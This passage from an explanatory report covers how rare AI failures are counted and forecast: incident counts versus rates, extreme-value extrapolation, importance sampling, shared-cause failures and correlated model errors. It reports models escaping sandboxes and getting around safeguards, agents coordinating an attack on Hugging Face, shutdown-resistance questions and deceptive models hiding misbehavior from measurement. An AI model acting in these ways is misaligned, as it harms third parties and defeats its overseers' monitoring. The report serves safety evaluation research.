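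Sharma and colleagues distinguished potential harm from actual harm, which they identified by looking for signs that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual distortion of actions in 0.018%. The search for actual harm covered moderate cases as well as severe ones, so the 0.048% doesn't mean that most of the severe cases (0.076% of conversations) ended in harm. Moderate and severe cases of reality distortion together made up nearly 0.5% of conversations, so signs of actual harm appeared in roughly a tenth of them. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

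### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, gave a much-repeated count of AI misbehavior. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Examples included getting around safeguards, escaping from a closed test environment (a sandbox) and hijacking a website.

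The total combined real-world incidents with incidents from internal tests, including tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. It included failed attempts to get around safeguards as well as successful ones. The incidents varied in severity, and most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Some of these distinctions got lost as the story spread. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) described the tens of thousands of incidents as ones in which models "bypassed monitors and guardrails", which leaves out the failed attempts.

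The missing denominator is the total number of test runs and real tasks. Mills's sources said only that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% for 300,000 runs but 0.1% for 30 million. Tests and real use would also need separate denominators, because a combined rate would depend mainly on how much the companies test.

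Mills gives one example with a rate, in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it couldn't complete any other way. *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic graded all these cases as low in severity. The model had crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped and reported what it had done. At 1.5%, 2 million such runs would produce 30,000 incidents, possibly none of them serious.

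The count also depends on what we treat as one incident. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test. This is one incident if we count attacks and hundreds if we count misbehaving agents. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) assigns two incidents to the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both. Tens of thousands of incidents might then be reduced to a much shorter list of faults to fix.

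Mother Jones notes that by late September, OpenAI had publicly described six instances of concerning behavior under a new reporting policy. The gap between six and tens of thousands means there could be serious cases the public hasn't heard about, but it doesn't show that there are any, because the larger number includes failed attempts and behavior that testers deliberately provoked.

### When to use a count and when to use a rate

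People who deal with the consequences of incidents need to know how many there are. A crisis helpline has to plan for the number of people a chatbot refers to it, even if they are a small share of the chatbot's users. If each incident takes an hour to review, 30,000 incidents will take one investigator about 17 years of full-time work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in September that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

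The count is also the right measure for total harm, provided the incidents are graded by severity. Society bears the harm from all of a chatbot's conversations, and that harm is no smaller because the incidents are a small share of them.

But an incident count grows as more people use a model. ChatGPT's growth from 700 million to 1.2 billion weekly users would have raised its incidents by about 70% if nothing else had changed. OpenAI would have had to cut the failure rate by more than 40% to keep the count level. For the same reason, a count can't show which of two models behaves better. Suppose one chatbot has 2,000 incidents in a billion conversations and another has 200 in 10 million. The first has ten times as many incidents, but a user of the second is ten times as likely to encounter one in any conversation.

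The number of incidents found in testing also depends on how much a company tests. A company that doubles its testing will find about twice as many incidents with the same model, so ranking companies by this number would penalize those that test the most.

An overall rate can also mislead because it depends on the mix of conversations. In the Claude study, around 40% of conversations involved software development, where disempowerment potential was very rare, while about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential. Suppose a chatbot with 76,000 severe cases in 100 million conversations gains another 100 million conversations about code, none of them harmful. Its rate would fall by half, from 0.076% to 0.038%, but the number of severe cases would stay the same. Separate rates for each kind of conversation would show no improvement.

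Which model ranks as worse can also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents in deployment by multiplying failure rates by a volume of queries. On a set of 90 prompts, Google's small Gemma model failed to refuse in 14.14% of replies but produced almost no gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS failed to refuse less often but produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies.

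Error rates can be used to rank models if every model is given the same queries and judged by the same definition of an error. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) estimates how many errors of different severities various models would make per million queries. It estimates about 3,000 errors it calls catastrophic for the best models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and between 53,000 and 63,000 for two much smaller models. The test used about 4,000 queries per model, so these estimates represent about 12 errors for the best models and more than 200 for the worst. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large.

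At the highest severity level, the same table lists 250 errors per million queries for one Mistral model and none for another. Each rate is based on about 4,000 queries, so the difference is a single error.

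## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

When two models differ by a single error in 4,000 queries, a longer test may show which is worse. But some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Even Deployment Simulation couldn't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Researchers have therefore developed ways to estimate the probability of failures they haven't yet seen.

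Most of these methods rely on the fact that a language model generates text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that it produces a given behavior when the model answers it once. This probability provides information that a pass/fail test misses, because a query that didn't fail in one try might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 50 or 1 in a billion.

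In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues show how much testing a single answer to each request can miss. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with one answer built from the model's most likely next word at each step.

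| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tie on one try but not on 10,000. The last column may be somewhat too high, because a model graded the answers and had 10,000 chances per request to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that never produced a harmful answer would still be counted in that column. The grader's error rate was probably lower than that, since Olmo's figure is only 17.9%.

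A tester can measure an elicitation probability by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones. If the behavior is writing one specific sentence, the tester can find its probability with less computation by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each word in the sentence, given the words before it.

### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

In February 2025, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for forecasting how high elicitation probabilities will go in a deployment much larger than the test. It has five steps:

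1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note S, the share of test queries that score at least that high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
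5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score at which S = 1/n. This is ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back to a probability with p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Step 5 uses the formula as given in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) because the original paper has the wrong sign in front of b.

Suppose that in an invented test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the tenth riskiest has a probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). To keep the arithmetic simple, we fit the line to these two points alone, which gives a ≈ −8.00 and b ≈ −22.4. Going from the tenth riskiest query (the top 1 in 100) to the riskiest (the top 1 in 1,000), the size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Because the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a quarter of its current size with every further factor of ten.

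| Queries | Size of exponent | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that fails about once in 18 tries.

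The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of once-in-a-century floods. Just as averages of many observations tend to follow a bell curve, almost regardless of what we average, the highest of many observations tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. A forecaster can therefore look only at the few highest-scoring queries. For one of the three types, the Gumbel distribution, log S becomes nearly a straight line at high scores. Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

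The theory doesn't guarantee that elicitation scores follow the Gumbel shape, or that the top ten of 1,000 are extreme enough for the line to be straight. Jones and colleagues justify the choice mainly by testing it, and partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the Gumbel shape isn't quite enough to guarantee a straight line. If the scores follow a bell curve, their maximums tend toward the Gumbel shape, but log S keeps bending downward.

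### Three quantities to forecast

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three different things:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. "Worst" here means most likely to produce the behavior, not most harmful.
- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. It counts queries that produce the behavior routinely.
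- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which becomes the familiar 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if every query has the same p.

Two more invented models, each given a million different queries, show why the difference matters. Model C's elicitation probability is 1 in a million on every query. Model D's is 90% on a single query and zero on the rest.

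| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1 in a million | 90% |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 90% |
| Expected failures | 1 | 0.9 |

The two models fail about equally often, so a frequency-weighted judgment would barely separate them. But D's developer can find and fix one query, while C's developer has no particular query to fix.

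### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models from 2024. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or a key word in it. Their "log-normal" baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones.

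The table gives the average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale, where 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity | Extreme-value fit | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

When misuse forecasts used 900 queries to predict the worst-query risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, including some with only 100 test queries, 72% were. The extreme-value fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

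An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is large for a method that usually comes within a factor of ten. If 72% of forecasts had errors below 1, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Most of those misses probably did little practical harm. The chance of writing one exact sentence can be extremely small, and mistaking 10⁻²⁰ for 10⁻¹⁶ wouldn't change anyone's decision. In absolute terms, the average errors were all below 0.02.

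Two other experiments came closer to real concerns. In one, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In some cases, no test query produced harmful instructions more than half the time, but some later query did. The method predicted that such a query would appear in 75% of those cases.

In the other, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics such as whether to resist a shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. On questions where no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, the errors were 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. The forecasts were only modestly better in these cases, which are the ones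 where a developer most needs them.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Jones and colleagues relied on specific sentences because sampling whole answers takes a lot of computation. If a query fails once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to estimate the rate for that query alone. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed with *importance sampling*. They sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common, and then corrected for how much less likely the original model is to write each one.

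The correction is a weight for each sampled answer x:

weight(x) = probability that the original writes x / probability that the unsafe version writes x.

With k samples, the estimated elicitation probability is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by k.

In an invented example, a model can give only three answers to a query: a refusal and two harmful answers, X and Y. A tester draws 500 answers from the unsafe version.

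| Answer | Probability, original | Probability, unsafe version | Weight | Times drawn | Weight × times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 104 | 0.0416 |
| Y | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 95 | 0.0095 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | – | 301 | 0 |

The weights of the harmful answers add up to 0.0511. Dividing by 500 gives 0.000102, close to the true value of 0.0001. If the tester had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

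The example has only three answers, so the tester could have read the result off the second column. A real model can write too many harmful answers to list. But once an answer is written, a computer can calculate how likely each version was to write it, and the weights depend only on those probabilities.

The estimate is right on average as long as the unsafe version can write everything the original can, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the original also gives a third harmful answer, Z, with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.00001. The true elicitation probability is now 0.0002. In 500 draws, Z will almost certainly not appear, so the estimate will stay near 0.0001. If Z does appear, its weight of 10 will raise the estimate to about 0.02, which is about 100 times the true value.

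The unsafe version therefore has to fail in the same ways as the original, only more often. Angell and colleagues find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and partly remove it while the model writes. They can also blend in the original's word choices, or switch to the original after the first few words. An automatic search picks the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

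On the harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested two other faults, flattering the user and making things up, and the reduction was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two. However, 10,000 direct samples can't confirm an estimate much below 1 in 10,000, which is where the method would be most useful. The tests covered only small models and single questions. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which outsiders often lack.

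Pernice and Aranguri also use an unsafe version of the model in their forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They blend it with the original in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the pure original. For example, if blends with 50%, 60% and 70% of the original complied in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of tries, extending the trend would give a rate of one in a million for the original. They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original's share increased, but they have no theory that implies it must.

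Their "30×" refers to a narrower task than estimating a rate. They took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify which ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 tries. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. It also beat importance sampling, but only a simple version that lacked the tuning Angell and colleagues used.

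### Reaching severe outputs in steps

Outsiders who can only send queries to a model need another approach. RARETRAP, the method that Eshra and colleagues developed and tested on enormously long or repetitive answers, reaches a severe behavior through a series of milder ones:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and score the severity of each response, for instance by its length.
2. Find the score that the worst 10% of responses reach.
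3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those responses, rejecting any change that takes the score back below that level, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity.

Each round makes the behavior about ten times as common, so the estimate is the share of the final set that reaches the target, multiplied by 0.1 once for each completed round.

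The target for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its high reasoning setting, was an answer of 20,000 tokens. The threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached 20,000, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries. That many random prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few to estimate a rate.

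Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases where the behavior was common enough for direct sampling to work. In each case, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within direct sampling's margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. They also report estimates from as few as 200 queries, but in those cases at least 10% of the first responses already reached the target, so RARETRAP skipped the later steps and just counted those responses.

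In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used 8 million generated texts to study much rarer outputs, which they estimate would occur once in a hundred trillion samples. That probability is too small to check by direct sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, these experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories.

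### When the estimates go wrong

All these estimates apply to a particular source of queries, and people may start using a model in ways that the test didn't cover. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source and didn't study what happens when they don't. They suggest updating the forecasts with real queries during deployment, which would help with gradual changes in how people use the model.

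Users who adapt are harder to account for, because they don't pick their queries at random. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. The rewordings often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A user who keeps rephrasing a question can find such a wording by accident, and a user who wants a harmful answer will look for one.

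Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be a harder test.

Ten extreme points are also a small sample. In the invented example above, the riskiest of 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, and the forecast for 100,000 queries was 1 in 49. If that query's probability had been 1 in 500, the forecast would be 1 in 17. If it had been 1 in 2,000, the forecast would be 1 in 177. A line through ten points moves less than a line through two, but chance still affects it a good deal. When Jones and colleagues averaged their forecasts of behavior frequency over many random test sets, the logarithmic error fell from 0.80 to 0.38, but a developer with only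 one test set can't do this.

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the error mathematically and found that fitting a line to the top ten usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that 34% of the estimates were too low.

### Failures with no milder precursor

A forecast based on the top ten scores will be too low if a particular kind of query, absent from the test, makes the model fail in a way that other queries don't come close to, because those scores contain no trace of the failure. RARETRAP has the same difficulty, since it can reach severe failures only by passing through intermediate degrees of severity. Importance sampling can measure the failure only if the tester already has a query that produces it.

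Schwarzer and Niekum built experiments around this problem. In one, an AI system navigated a grid, and 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. A small test set would usually contain none of these layouts (0.15 on average), while the deployment set would contain about three. In another experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and a few prompts were optimized to extract it. In one illustrative run, the line predicted that the most effective of about 2,000 prompts would have a 35% chance of getting the password, but the actual figure was 93%.

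To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast one from the other, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Without a safeguard, this can make the model more predictable by making it worse. In the illustrative run, the forecast and the actual figure converged at about 98%. For their main experiments, they therefore blocked adjustments that would raise the risk from any prompt.

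With that safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords about 60-fold, so the typical error on the logarithmic scale fell roughly eightfold. It also made leaks far less likely. Ordinary safety training on the same prompts reduced leaks just as much, but it improved the forecasts less and changed the model's everyday behavior over 100 times as much. The main language model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the effect was smaller in a trial of a model with 8 billion. The training pool also contained the same kind of rare attack as the final test, but a developer can't include a kind of failure nobody has discovered.

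## Failures that share a cause and failures that occur by chance

A *systematic failure* has a shared cause, so it recurs wherever that cause is present. In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, for example, a system fails each time it encounters the trap-filled layouts or password-stealing prompts. An *idiosyncratic failure* happens by chance in one interaction and is little help in predicting the next.

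*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it. That failure is systematic, because anyone who asks about the procedure is likely to get the same bad advice until someone replaces the document. If the assistant had the right document but happened to garble one number, the failure would be idiosyncratic, and the next technician would probably get the correct number.

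### The same rate in two models

Two hypothetical models, E and F, each fail on 1 in 100,000 queries on average. Model E has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on every query. Model F always fails on 1 query in 100,000 and never fails on the others. A test that runs each query once would find about the same number of failures in both.

A user who gets a bad answer from E can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, but F will give the bad answer every time. Even with E, asking again helps only if the user notices the failure and can undo it, since a second attempt won't restore a deleted file.

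As with models C and D, only one developer, F's, has particular queries to fix. If those queries all fail for the same reason, a single repair may fix them all. E's developer has to make the whole model more reliable or check every answer.

The developer is also to blame for different things in the two cases. If a tester had tried E's failing query before release, the model would almost certainly have answered it well, so it would be unfair to blame the developer for missing that query. The developer is still responsible for releasing a model with that failure rate. With F, a single try would have exposed the problem, and once a user has reported it, the developer has a chance to prevent every repeat.

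### A clean month

In another invented example, a chatbot handles a million conversations a day and fails in ten of them on average. Each conversation could fail independently, or all the failures could come from a trigger, such as a search tool going down, that occurs on a random 1% of days and causes 1,000 failures each time. The average is the same in both cases, but the results of a 30-day trial would be very different.

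| | Scattered failures | Triggered failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day with none | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 30 days with none | about 1 in 10¹³⁰ | 74% |
| Likely total in 30 days | 265 to 335 | 0, or else 1,000 or more |

The 74% is 0.99³⁰, the chance that the trigger does not occur for 30 days in a row. In the other 26% of trials, the tester sees at least 1,000 failures, an average of 33 a day, which is more than three times the true average. So no 30-day trial of this chatbot can give an accurate estimate.

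A clean trial is especially misleading if the tester assumes that failures are independent. In that case, 30 million conversations without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10 million, but the true rate is a hundred times higher. The tester has only 30 observations, one per day, of whether the trigger appears, and would need 299 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it once.

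Once some failures have occurred, the daily counts can reveal the problem. If failures are independent, the variance of the counts is about equal to their average. In the triggered case, it is 990 times the average. Pan and colleagues warn that records of AI failures in the field can show such excess variation, and they recommend statistical models that allow for it.

### Finding out whether failures share a cause

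The simplest check is to run the same query many times. Rabanser and colleagues use this idea to score an agent's consistency. They run the agent several times on each task, find the share p of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always fails on 10 tasks out of 100 and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, while an agent that fails in 10% of its runs on every task scores 0.64.

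This score is nearly useless for rare failures, because E would get 0.99996 and F would get 1. A tester can instead rerun only the queries that failed. In 1,000 reruns of a failed query, E would most likely give no bad answers, while F would give 1,000.

Reruns can still mislead if the cause of a failure is outside the query. If a search tool was down on Tuesday and a tester reruns the failed queries on Wednesday, when the tool is working again, the queries will succeed and Tuesday's failures will seem to have occurred by chance. The tester has to rerun the queries under the original conditions.

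Another check is to group the failures by situation, such as date, language, customer or tool. Suppose 240 of 300 failures happened in conversations where a search timed out, and only 2% of all conversations had a timeout. The failure rate in those conversations is then nearly 200 times the rate elsewhere, which points strongly to a shared cause. But anyone who tries enough groupings will find a cluster by luck, and checking whether the pattern holds in new data helps rule that out.

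### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones:

error = bias² + variance.

Here the error is the average squared distance between a model's answers and the right answer. Bias is the distance from the model's average answer to the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2, no variance and an error of 4. A model that answers 8 and 12 equally often is right on average, so it has no bias, but its variance and error are both 4.

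In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask how very capable models will fail. Such a model might consistently pursue a goal its developers didn't intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors in every run and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

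The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numerical answers.

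Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long reasoning is often a sign that a question is hard, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimization algorithm, and bias fell much faster than variance as the models got larger.

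The team also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. As with retrying E and F, averaging removes errors that differ from run to run but not those that every run shares. Averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM disputes this in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, arguing that consistency stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. He also points out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so a model with very little error of either kind can score as highly incoherent, and that score doesn't show it would be unable to pursue a harmful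 goal. He adds that a deceptive model might look incoherent but friendly while anyone is measuring it.

In replies to the post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They defended the measure, arguing that a deceptive model would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want, which would count as bias.

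That defense is weaker for a model that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose an agent passes a pass/fail check with probability p, and we score a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the error-incoherence is p. An agent that sabotages 1 run in 100 therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, whether it does so by accident or on purpose. Likewise, if a broken tool makes an agent fail in 10% of the runs it affects, 90% of the resulting error counts as variance even though the failures share a cause. Variance therefore doesn't rule out a systematic failure, though bias is good evidence of one.

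*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible than a short one, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. The critique accepts that the correlation exists, so a tester can still expect errors in long runs to be harder to reproduce.

The study's tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe none of them involved serious flaws in what training rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, may be an example.

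### When copies fail together

Engineers often protect a system by duplicating its parts. If each of two pumps fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies, independently of the other, both will fail in only 1 in a million. But a flood could disable both pumps at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and trace the first guideline on modeling them to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, calls them major contributors to the risk from nuclear power plants.

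The usual way to estimate the problem is the beta-factor model, which Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat describe as the de facto choice because a major safety standard, IEC 61508, considers it. The model assigns a share β of each part's failures to a common cause. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that this cause disables every part in the group at the same time. For two parts that each fail with probability p,

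chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If 10% of the pumps' failures have a common cause, both pumps fail in about 1 of 10,000 emergencies, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third pump would barely help, because the common cause would disable it too.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a common-cause failure in software by a shared cause and a *coupling mechanism*, which links the parts so that they fail together. Copies of a language model have the same trained parameters, so they share any fault that training left in them. A shared prompt, a shared tool or messages between the copies can then provide the coupling. METR, an AI evaluation organization, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200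 agents on an unsanctioned message board took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. These agents shared a message board, so we can't count them as independent observations.

Suppose a developer tries to guard against failures in models E and F by having three copies of the model answer each query and going with the majority. With E, this safeguard fails only when at least two copies fail by chance on the same query, which happens about once in 3 billion queries. With F, all three copies fail on the same queries, so the failure rate stays at 1 in 100,000. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents as if their failures were independent.

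Using different models should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used two public collections of results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the other 349 models and 12,032 questions.

In the smaller collection of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to agree more. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they had the data, for architecture and size. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer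 more than 99.8% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline for this comparison, because some wrong answers tempt almost anyone. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the pattern, because two strong models that both find the right answer would appear to make the same mistake. Wrong answers on an exam aren't misbehavior, so the study doesn't measure how often two models would both delete a file or both lie about a search.

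When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In many cases, it especially overrated models from its own company. OpenAI used one of its own models to grade the others in Deployment Simulation, so the grader may have missed some failures for the same reason the other models made them.

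Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a language model picked at random from a set, around 20% got none. Applying to several employers is also a form of redundancy, but it protects applicants less when the employers' models make similar judgments. Some agreement is expected even from perfect models, since some applicants suit the job better than others. The same correlation is one objection to comparing a model's error rate with that of human professionals, who are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

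### Whether systematic failures should count for more

If we care only about expected harm, failures that share a cause should count the same as equally severe failures that occur by chance. The chatbot with the trigger and the one with scattered failures both average ten failures a day.

That comparison assumes nobody repairs anything. Over 1,000 days, the scattered failures would add up to about 10,000. The triggered ones would too if the developer did nothing, but removing the trigger after its first appearance would keep their total to about 1,000. Such a repair is also easier to confirm. For F, the developer can rerun each query that used to fail. For E, the developer would need about 3 million answers from each version to get even modest evidence that a change had halved the failure rate. So a systematic failure that the developer has found and can fix should arguably count for less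 than a chance failure with the same past rate.

The case for giving more weight to failures that share a cause is strongest when the harm is irreversible. If a model gives the wrong opening hours 1,000 times in one day, the errors are a nuisance, but they help the developer find the fault. If each failure wipes a company's records, 1,000 companies lose their data before anyone can fix the fault, and the people who might help them recover must respond to all of them at once. A backup system won't reduce the damage if it relies on the same model and fails on the same trigger.

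Deliberate misuse is another reason. Someone who wants a bad answer from E has to try about 100,000 times on average, but anyone who discovers one of F's failing queries can get the bad answer every time and tell other people how.

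## Grading how bad each failure is

Adding up failures as different as giving a wrong opening time and wiping an archive requires a severity scale, a rule for placing each failure on it, and a weight for each level. The developer has to choose these weights because, unlike failure rates, they can't be measured.

### Severity in definitions of risk

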